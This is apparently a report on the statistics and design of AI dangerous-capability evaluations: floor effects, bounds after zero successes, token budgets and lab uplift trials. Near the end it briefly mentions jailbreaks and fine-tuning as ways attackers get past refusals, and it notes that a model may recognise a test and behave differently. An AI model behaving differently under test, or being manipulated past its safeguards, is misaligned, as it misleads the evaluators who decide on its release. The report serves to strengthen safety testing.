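Contest puzzles were not written for safety testing. Gekker and colleagues note that CSAW, a long-running student contest that several groups have used to test models, includes puzzles with little connection to security, such as finding a way through a maze. A model that fails at the maze may still be good at hacking. The usual human baseline, the time the first team took to solve a puzzle, can also mislead. Some cryptography puzzles require a long search through possible keys, so the first solution comes late even if the team knew at once what to do.

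A range is closer to a real attack, but it tests the later steps only if the model gets past the earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps in AISI's 32-step attack, so a typical attempt revealed nothing about its ability in the second half. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends dividing laboratory trials into segments and letting participants attempt each one even if they failed the one before. Testers could do the same on a range by starting some attempts halfway through, with the earlier steps already done.

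Neither type of suite can include every kind of software flaw. Gekker and colleagues ask, but do not answer, how testers could know that a suite contains enough similar challenges. With enough of them, a model that failed them all would probably fail others of the same type. They recommend some overlap between tasks because a capable model can fail a single task for reasons unrelated to its capability. Even the style of the code or a few irrelevant details can change a model's success rate.

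### When every task is too hard

Even when a suite covers every skill, its tasks may all be too difficult. Every model then scores zero, and testers cannot tell a weak model from one just below the danger level. Psychologists call this a *floor effect*.

A simple formula from educational testing shows how bad the problem can be. Each model has an ability *a*, each task has a difficulty *b*, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)), so a model has an even chance on tasks whose difficulty equals its ability. Suppose a weak model has an ability of 0, a much stronger one just below the capability threshold has an ability of 3, and each attempts 13 independent tasks once.

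| Difficulty of the tasks | Weak model fails all 13 | Near-threshold model fails all 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (too hard) | 97% | 53% |
| 3 (about right) | 53% | 0.01% |

The weak model is less than twice as likely as the near-threshold model to score zero on the hard tasks, so a zero there barely helps to tell them apart. A zero on the easier tasks would almost rule out the near-threshold model. Making a suite harder can therefore make a zero less informative, even though the tasks may look more like a serious attack.

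Gekker and colleagues recommend including tasks below the threshold so that testers can see when a model is approaching it. Easy tasks can also help reveal faults in the test, since a model that fails tasks that weaker models pass has probably run into one. Similarly, Google's older and newer hacking challenges together place Gemini 3 Pro's ability somewhere between single difficult steps and complete attacks, but the range is wide and the results give little idea of where the model falls within it.

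Partial credit can also help. One hacking benchmark that Gekker and colleagues discuss divides each task into sub-tasks and reports the average success rate on them. This measure is more useful when the concern is that a person might use the model for parts of an attack.

Most benchmarks in everyday use now have the opposite problem, or are heading for it. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which showed high or very high saturation, meaning the top models' scores had bunched together. Benchmark builders respond by writing harder tasks, and if the tasks are too hard, the next models all score zero.

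### Whether the scores track laboratory work

Even a suite with no empty cells would consist largely of proxies, and somebody has to check that they predict the real activity. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose checking this with similar but harmless tasks. Their example of a standard is that proxy scores should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on tasks not used to fit the prediction. That seems a low bar for an inability argument, as it could leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained.

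In biology, researchers have begun to compare proxies with the real activity in randomized trials. They give some novices AI models and the internet, and others only the internet, then measure what each group can do. Hong and colleagues ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Seventy-seven of them could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The five tasks used harmless materials to model the work of producing a virus, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

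The organizers had picked models that scored well on ProtocolQA and the VCT, among other tests. According to the evaluation organization METR (2026), one OpenAI model from that time outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But only 4 of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

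This trial also had a floor effect. The organizers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but there were so few completions that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Finer measures looked better for the AI group, which was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

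"No significant difference" is therefore a poor summary. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers decide in advance what size of effect would worry them and then check whether the data exclude it. Their example is a fivefold improvement. The trial's interval lies well below fivefold, so it is evidence against an effect that large for these novices and models, but it does not rule out a doubling.

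The pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory was far smaller, with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. On a standard three-day exercise with bacteria, three of the five with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. (The paper's totals after a second attempt do not add up for the group without AI.) Ten people are too few to establish whether the AI helped, and staff helped participants who got stuck. Volunteers who tried an earlier version of the AI system often got instructions to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A written test about protocols would be unlikely to catch such an error.

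Results from tests done on a computer are much more favorable to the models. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult questions and computer-based problems from eight biology benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. On the VCT, novices with AI scored 27.7%, above the expert baseline. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, cites a study in which non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol.

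The proxies seem to have overstated how much 2025 models could help a novice with lab work. One explanation is that novices could not use the models effectively. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so lack of use can't be the full explanation.

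Bad advice from the models probably also contributed to the null result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, examined a step that participants could do entirely on a computer, which was choosing the right materials and method for a later task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so their success rate at the practical work was about 41%, not the 21% implied by the original count. The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, so the null result may already be out of date.

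Developers should therefore be wary of relying on novices' clumsiness as a barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, well above what the organizers had expected. It offers less support on the harder tasks, which most people in both groups failed.

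If proxies usually overstate what a model can do for a novice, a low proxy score is better evidence of safety. METR notes that companies could use this reasoning until recently, because models did worse than experts on the benchmarks, but that models now beat the experts on most of them. METR also warns that trials may underestimate real-world effects, since users improve with practice and other people build tools around a model. Its trial tested only novices, whereas experts may be able to spot a model's errors and use the rest of its advice.

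A model's own score is not always an upper limit on what a person can do with it. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. But they also found that models alone often beat novices who had access to them, which suggests that the novices were using them badly.

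## What a run of failures rules out statistically

A model that fails every task in a suite may still be able to do some similar tasks. The number of failures sets an upper limit on the share it could plausibly do. Doctors use the same calculation to limit the plausible risk of a new treatment that has not yet harmed anyone.

### The bound after zero successes

Suppose a model can do a share *p* of all the tasks in a domain, and testers draw *n* of those tasks at random. The model fails any one of them with probability 1 − *p*, so it fails all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would make such a run of failures less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives an upper bound, at 95% confidence, of

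*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived the same formula for small medical trials. The "rule of three" approximates the bound as 3/*n*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, explained the rule to doctors. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, repeated it for surgeons reporting operations without complications, and recommended it when there were more than 30 patients.

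| Tasks failed | Exact bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% | 23.1% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro solved none of Google's 13 newer hacking challenges. Even if the challenges had been a random sample of such attacks, this result would not have ruled out that the model could complete one in five attacks of this kind.

The bound can be wrong up to 5% of the time. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) reports 256 runs of a simulated workflow without a success, although the true chance of success was 1 in 70, or 1.43%. The chance of that many failures in a row was 2.5%. The rule of three would have put the upper bound at 1.2%, below the true value. The Wilson interval, a slightly more cautious method, gave an upper bound of 1.48%, just above the true value.

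The error bars that most evaluators use are much worse here. They rest on the central limit theorem (CLT), and their width depends on √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the observed success rate. If the model fails every task, *s* is zero and so is the width of the error bars, as if the result were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson intervals or Bayesian methods for small suites.

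Bayesian methods combine the results with a prior, which describes what people believed beforehand, and the choice of prior matters a lot after zero successes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for medical scans that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old agent harmed about 0.15% of patients. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old risk. But someone who expected the two agents to be similar would end up 95% sure that the new agent's risk was below 0.11%. Testers of a new AI model can seldom argue that it will be similar to earlier models, because new models have tended to do better than the ones before them.

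All these calculations assume the testers drew their tasks at random. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. A safety argument needs the second figure, but nobody has a list of every possible hacking task to draw from.

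Published scores can also leave out the number of trials, which the formula needs. Two successes in 500 trials is a rate of 0.4%, which a developer might round to 0%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% does not establish that there were no successes unless the developer also gives the number of trials or the rounding rule.

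### Related tasks count for less

The formula counts every failure as a separate piece of evidence. But failures on ten puzzles that depend on the same cryptographic trick may amount to only one piece, because a model that can't apply the trick will fail all ten.

The standard correction divides the number of tasks by the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, to get the effective number. Here *m* is the number of tasks in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With 100 tasks in ten equal families and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the effective number is about 18. The bound after 100 failures then rises from 3% to about 15%. If the correlation were 1, the suite would yield ten independent results and the bound would be 26%.

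Kaur calls this correction a heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. For the same 100 tasks, the bound under that model is about 10%. The 15% figure is therefore rough, but both methods give a bound more than three times the one calculated from the raw count.

Corrections of this size occur in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analysed a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error, so the test was about as informative as one with 1,000 unrelated questions.

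When a model fails every task, its results can't be used to estimate the correlation, because they are all identical. Testers have to estimate it from models that solve some of the tasks and assume it is similar for the model they are testing.

Miller warns against pooling repeated attempts at one task, the extreme case of related results, as if they were answers to different questions. Gemini 3 Pro's 10 to 200 attempts at each of 13 challenges therefore count as 13 results for generalizing to other challenges. Kaur makes a similar point about human testers. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, choosing each in light of the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would mean starting again with a different expert or a fresh random seed.

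### The part of the domain that the suite omits

Suppose the testers draw their tasks at random from four-fifths of a domain and omit the other fifth entirely. After 50 failures, they can put the success rate in the tested part at no more than 5.8%. The failures set no limit on the omitted part, where the model might succeed every time. The bound on average success over the whole domain is therefore

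0.8 × 5.8% + 0.2 × 100% ≈ 25%.

The bound is 21% after 300 failures and 20% after a million. More tasks of the same kind cannot lower it below 20%.

Replacing ten of the original 50 tasks with tasks from the omitted fifth of the domain would help far more. If the model still failed all 50, the upper bound on its success rate across the whole domain would fall from 25% to 5.8%. The bound for the formerly omitted part alone would fall from 100% to 26%, which is higher than the overall bound because only ten tasks would cover that part.

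Without moving any tasks, the testers can lower the bound only by making what Kaur calls a linking assumption, a claim that connects the tested tasks to the untested ones. If they could show that the model's success rate in the omitted fifth was at most three times the highest rate they allow for the tested part, the bound would be about 8%. They would need separate evidence for such a claim. The "fifth" is also an estimate, and testers who have no idea how much they left out cannot calculate a bound.

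An average can hide a narrow skill even when the test covers every task family. If a model fails 50 independent tasks in each of 20 families, the upper bound on its average success rate is 0.3%, but its rate in any one family could still be almost 6%.

Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study the related problem of how common a species could be if an ecologist has surveyed *n* sites without finding it. If there are *M* possible species, a simple bound that covers all the unseen ones at once with 95% confidence is ln(*M*/0.05)/*n*. With one species, this is the rule of three, or about 3/*n*. With 20, it doubles to about 6/*n*, because the ecologist picks out the missing species after seeing the results, and some may be missing by chance.

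The same formula applies to families of tasks. Suppose a model succeeds in some of 20 families but fails all 50 tasks in each of the others. A tester who had chosen one of the failed families before seeing the results could conclude that the model's success rate in that family is below 6%. To make a claim that covers every failed family, the tester would have to allow for success rates of up to 12%.

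Colombi and colleagues prove that if the number of possible categories is unlimited, as it may be for kinds of attack, no useful bound fixed in advance holds in every case. They instead offer bounds that adapt to the data, which hold if the categories' probabilities have a finite sum. But their method assumes that any species could be found at any site. A fixed suite does not meet this condition, because it cannot reveal a kind of attack that its builders left out.

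### Many attempts at one task

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 63%, because 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63. A safety argument usually has to consider the best result across all attempts, since an attacker may need only one success.

This makes failures on a single task less reassuring than they look. Google made at most 200 attempts at any of its 13 challenges. Even if all 200 failed, the success rate per attempt could still be 1.5%, and a user with 20 attempts and the same set-up might then have a one-in-four chance of succeeding. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker's chance of success is no more than 5%, testers need about 58 failed attempts for every attempt the attacker can make. For an attacker with 100 attempts, that is more than 5,800.

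*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much repetition can matter for refusals. The study gave five small open models 313 harmful requests and used another model to judge the answers. With one answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. With 10,000 answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The exact percentages are uncertain, because a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. But the figures ranged from 18% to 99.5% across the five models, so a constant error of that size cannot explain them.

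The 63% figure depends on the attempts being independent. If a model has a 1% chance against every target on each attempt, repeated attempts at the same target raise the chance of success. If it always succeeds against one target in 100 and never against the others, 100 attempts at the same target are no better than one, although an attacker who tries 100 randomly chosen targets still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A missing tool or a gap in knowledge can make attempts fail together in this way. Dependence can also help the attacker, because a person who reads the errors from one attempt can improve the next.

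An intruder whose first failure alerts the defenders may not get another chance. In biology, an attempt can take weeks of laboratory work, and a novice may be unable to tell which of 100 suggested plans is right without trying them. But someone developing a software attack can often practise on a private copy of the program as many times as they like, so the best of many attempts is the more relevant measure in that case.

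### Estimating rates too small to observe

Running thousands of attempts is impractical when a task takes an AI agent hours, so researchers look for indirect ways to estimate small success rates.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the queries most likely to produce the behavior. For each query they measure an "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer shows the behavior, which can be tiny without being zero. They then check how quickly the ten highest values rise. With 1,000 queries, for example, they can compare the thresholds for the top 1% and the top 0.1%, and extend the trend to the top 0.001%, which matters when users send 100,000 queries. To do this, they transform each probability *p* into −ln(−ln *p*). Among the highest values, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of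 queries.

The researchers tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings the figure was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. The forecasts depend on future queries resembling the tested ones, which is doubtful for attackers who change their approach when it fails. The method also needs some probabilities above zero, because there is no trend to extend if the only data are complete failures at long tasks.

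Angell and colleagues alter the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. The method matches the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It suits harmful answers that a model can already give but rarely does. To use it on a missing skill, testers would first need a version of the model that sometimes succeeds, and finding one would already teach them a good deal.

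Testers can also start some attempts at a long task, such as an attack on a simulated network, partway through. Suppose an attack has four necessary steps and the model completes each one 10% of the time once it gets there. It would complete the whole attack once in 10,000 attempts on average, so a tester who made 400 full attempts would probably see only failures. If the tester made 100 attempts from the start of each step, about ten would succeed at each, and multiplying the four rates would give a reasonable estimate of the success rate for the whole attack. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) lists conditions under which this reasoning fails. The prepared starting points may differ from the situations a model reaches by itself, attempts may share a hidden cause, the agent may improve between attempts, or it may find a route that skips a step.

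### The suite as a detector of capable models

A bound on the success rate does not give the probability that a model is dangerous. To estimate that probability, testers can return to Kaur's *q*₁, the chance that the whole suite flags a capable model (the suite's *sensitivity*), and *q*₀, the chance that it flags an incapable one (the suite's *false-alarm rate*).

Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a model is capable, and the suite has a false-alarm rate of 5%. If its sensitivity is 60%, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model with a low score is nevertheless capable:

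(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 15%.

With a sensitivity of 95%, the 0.40 becomes 0.05 and the answer falls to about 2%. The table also shows the results when the experts initially think the model is probably capable.

| Sensitivity | Chance that a low-scoring model is capable (prior 30%) | The same chance (prior 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | 50% |
| 80% | 8% | 33% |
| 95% | 2% | 11% |

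A test suite's coverage limits its sensitivity, the share of capable models it detects. Suppose every capable model has one dangerous skill, equally likely to lie in any of five areas, and the suite tests four of them perfectly. It will detect 80% of capable models, and adding tasks in the same four areas cannot raise that figure. How reassuring a low score is also depends on the prior probability that the model is capable, which should usually rise from one generation of models to the next. A developer that keeps using the same suite should therefore find the same low score less reassuring with each generation.

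How low the probability must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one should allow release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1 in 100. With a 30% prior, even the suite with 95% sensitivity leaves odds of about 1 in 44, so the regulator would need a suite with a sensitivity of about 98%.

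To measure sensitivity, testers need models they know to be capable, which Kaur calls positive controls. Developers often build such models, Kaur writes, but almost none report how often their tests detect them. Testers also need many positive controls, because the zero-success formula applies to the suite's own misses. If a suite detects five out of five capable models, its true sensitivity could be as low as 55%. To show that it was at least 95%, testers would need 59 different capable models and no misses. If the model under test recognizes the test and behaves differently, the suite's real sensitivity is lower than the sensitivity measured with positive controls.

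Making a test more discriminating can take less effort than making it longer. Kaur compares a benchmark with a skilled campaign. On the benchmark, a risky model gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time and an acceptable model 0.05% of the time. The campaign succeeds against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers on the benchmark. The campaign's rates are invented, but they illustrate why a few strong attempts may provide more evidence than thousands of weak ones.

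Putting a cautious bound into Bayes' rule can understate a risk. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gave an upper bound of 0.023% on the false-alarm rate, which implied a 1.8% chance that the baby had the disorder. Their best estimate of the rate was lower, about 1 in 14,000, and implied a 5.3% chance. Similarly, someone who assumes that a capability test raises many false alarms will give too little weight to a real success.

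### Gaps in testing as models improve

A suite may be good at detecting moderately dangerous models and poor at detecting very dangerous ones. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this mathematically. They place every model on a single scale of danger, *y*, and give the tests a detection rate, *r*(*y*), at each point on it. Testers judge a model by the highest level of danger that they detect. If the model's true level is *Y* and the threshold is *T*, the chance that they miss the crossing is

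exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *T* to *Y*.

Only tests with a difficulty between the threshold and the model's true level can show that the model has crossed the threshold. Passing an easier test doesn't show this, and the model will fail harder tests even if it has crossed it.

In one example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. If the detection rate is modest throughout, testers have a little under a 10% chance of missing the crossing by the time a model reaches 10. If the rate drops sharply above 6, perhaps because nobody had the money to build harder tests, that chance rises to about 40%. With a starting rate four times as high and the same drop, the chance is only about 10%, because testers would probably catch the crossing between 5 and 6. If the threshold lies well beyond the point where testing falls off, the chance of a miss exceeds 80% at either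 starting rate.

Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the testing budget between tests near the estimated level of current models and tests for more severe dangers. Testing only near the current level leaves testers unprepared for a sudden jump in capability. If they test only at the threshold, they get little warning that models are approaching it.

The percentages come from invented detection rates, and the researchers say that the rates of real suites are hard to infer. They also assume that tests never raise false alarms and that danger has only one dimension. Because AI models' skills are uneven, a real suite may have gaps at the level of danger it tests as well as above it.

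## How test conditions hold scores down

Whoever designs a test chooses its conditions as well as its tasks. The conditions include the model's tools, its time limit, the number of answers it may submit and whether it finds out that an answer was wrong. They also include the agent software, which passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. One of the most important is the token budget, the amount of text that the model may read and write during an attempt. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

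A suite can include every kind of task and still have poor coverage if the testers run all of it under one restrictive condition. Suppose a model fails all 300 randomly chosen hacking tasks on a budget of one million tokens per task. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on its success rate, but only for that budget. With 50 million tokens per task, it might solve a third of the tasks.

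Testers can often rank combinations of conditions by how generous they are, so they do not have to try every one. A model that fails a task with a large budget and good tools will usually fail it with a small budget and poor tools. One test under generous conditions can therefore replace many under tighter ones, provided its conditions are at least as generous as any an attacker could arrange.

### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

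In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) measured how much the conditions matter. Inference compute is the computing a model uses while working on a task, as opposed to the computing used to train it. They ran six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The models were three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, dating from May 2025 to March 2026.

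All the runs used the same simple agent software, with three changes from common practice. The researchers raised the token budgets, often to at least ten times the usual level. When a run grew long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary to keep going. It could also submit up to 999 answers, although a separate language model ended the run if it classified the answers as repetitive.

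Each model ran each task ten times. In five runs, it learned after every submission whether the answer was correct (or, in medicine, how many points it had earned). In the other five, it saw only a message that its answer had been saved.

The study also reused AISI's results from two cyber benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models. Ten of them had tried 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and five had tried The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network attack. These models had five runs per task and were told whether they had succeeded.

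The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, from raising the typical published budget to the study's limit. Where published budgets vary, the gain is measured from the highest.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Average gain | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All 6 |
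| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 3 of 6 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1 or 2 of 6, depending on feedback |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 71 | Not given | 50 million | Not calculated | All 10 |
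| The Last Ones | 1 | Not given | 100 million | Not calculated | 3 of 5 |

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the budget increased by only 37%. The highest published budget was already close to the study's limit. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, slightly less than the gain on FrontierMath. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference.

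Other AISI publications suggest how much larger token budgets raise scores on the cyber benchmarks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

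Newer models usually benefit more from a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, and on three of them, including the capture-the-flag tasks, the improvement was significantly larger on harder tasks. A developer that keeps the same budget from one generation to the next may therefore underestimate each new model more than the previous one.

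AISI uses time horizons to show how much a larger token budget helps. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on the capture-the-flag tasks, it was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since AISI estimates that the longest task in the suite takes a person about 12 hours.

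Models can sometimes show an ability even on a tight token budget. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on AISI's longest narrow cyber tasks with only 2.5 million tokens.

### How to read a curve of success against tokens

To plot success rate against token budget, testers record how many tokens each run had used when the model first submitted a correct answer. The success rate at any budget is the share of runs that had succeeded within that many tokens. A single set of long runs therefore also gives the results for every smaller budget.

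The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so each doubling of the budget takes up the same width. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat if the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points, or one point per tenfold increase in budget.

If a model's score is still rising when the test reaches its token limit, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's best performance. AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. Using the 5% figure to argue that the model can't do the task would be badly wrong.

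A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the model may have reached the limit of its ability or something other than the budget may be limiting its score. On The Last Ones, the curve for the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off low, apparently because the model could go no further. The curve for Mythos Preview also levelled off, but only after the model had completed most of the steps.

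A success curve can stay flat at zero because the token budget runs out before the first success. If AISI had stopped every run of The Last Ones at 10 million tokens, the curve for completed attacks would have stayed at zero for every model. A curve for steps completed could have shown that some models were still making progress.

Long tasks are especially likely to score zero because the token budget is too small. For 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared how long a person takes with the fewest tokens any model had needed. Tasks that take a person a minute needed thousands of tokens and hour-long tasks needed millions, while week-long work takes billions. Individual tasks varied a lot around this trend, but testers can use it as a rough check. If a task would take an expert a week and the budget is 10 million tokens, failure is very weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

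When models got feedback, about 39% of the failed runs on TerminalBench ended because the tokens ran out. On SWE-Bench Pro the figure was about 1%, and nearly all the other failed runs ended because the model kept repeating itself. More tokens might rescue a run that ran out of them, but a model that keeps submitting the same wrong answer probably needs a fresh start, a hint or a better tool.

Fresh attempts raised HealthBench scores substantially, even though longer runs did not. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Average success rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath, where some of the newest models did slightly worse. HealthBench's curve was therefore flat partly because the model had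 only one run.

### Extra submissions and feedback

Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks, by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where extra submissions added 25 points if the model learned which answers were wrong and 9 points if it did not. (The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by trying each option.)

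Whether testers should give feedback depends on the attack. Without feedback, a test would be too strict for software attacks that someone can practise on a private copy of the program. Instant feedback would make a test of laboratory work too easy.

Success rates also depend on the scoring rule. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later abandoned that answer. When they scored only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench. Counting the best answer therefore overstates the danger from an attacker who can't check the answers.

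McFadyen and colleagues note that they used one kind of agent software and only simple methods, so better software or a more elaborate search might raise scores further. Their figures are therefore more likely to understate than overstate what a determined user could achieve. They also list problems that could distort comparisons between models or benchmarks. FrontierMath contributed only 12 tasks, some of which the newer models may have seen in training, and the judge that ended repetitive runs may have been stricter on some benchmarks than others. The cyber results come from earlier tests with slightly different conditions.

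There is little reason to doubt that larger token budgets matter in hacking or that attackers could afford them. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Five runs at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 at the average price, a small sum for a company deciding whether to release a model.

AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", the points at which more tokens no longer let a model complete new tasks. Testers making an inability argument would also want to know what an attacker could spend. If the score is still rising at the largest budget any plausible attacker could afford, the score at that budget may be good enough for now, but it will need revising as prices fall.

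### Refusals scored as failures

A model can also score at or near zero because it refuses tasks. Suppose a model could solve 40% of a suite's tasks but refuses 90% of them at random. If the testers count refusals as failures, it will score about 4%. This score accurately describes what the model did but greatly understates its ability.

The difference between refusing a task and being unable to do it matters because attackers can sometimes get around refusals. They may find a prompt that tricks the model into answering (a "jailbreak"), weaken its safety training through a company's fine-tuning service, or steal its weights. None of these would help much if the model lacked the ability.

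Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, showed that the form of a question can change how often models refuse. They gave four older models about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons, and the models almost never refused. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe. Three models complied with only 10–15% of these, while GPT-4o complied with about half.

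One of the three was OpenAI's o1, which had answered at least 70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. A tester who used only the open-ended requests and scored refusals as failures would have given it no more than about 15%. The gap is wider than it would be in most test suites because the filter had selected the requests that models were most likely to refuse.

Even when refused tasks are left out of the total, the score can miss a dangerous ability, because the model may have refused the tasks that would have revealed it. *FUSE* makes the related point that harmfulness scores cannot measure risk on their own, because they cover only the responses a model gave.

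Evaluators therefore prefer a helpful-only version of the model. Companies can't always save a copy from before safety training, because they may train a model to be useful and to refuse in the same stage. In that case, they have to make a helpful-only version specially for the test.

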